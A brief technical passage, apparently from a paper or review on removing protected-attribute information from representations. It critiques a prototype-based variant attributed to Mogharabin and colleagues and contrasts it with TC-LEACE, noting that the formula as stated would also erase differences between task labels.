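Mogharabin and colleagues also suggest a version with a separate prototype for each combination of protected group and task label. This could target conditional leakage nonlinearly, which TC-LEACE can't do. But their formula compares every prototype with the average over everyone, so taken literally, it would also remove the differences between task labels. Comparing groups only within the same label would avoid this.
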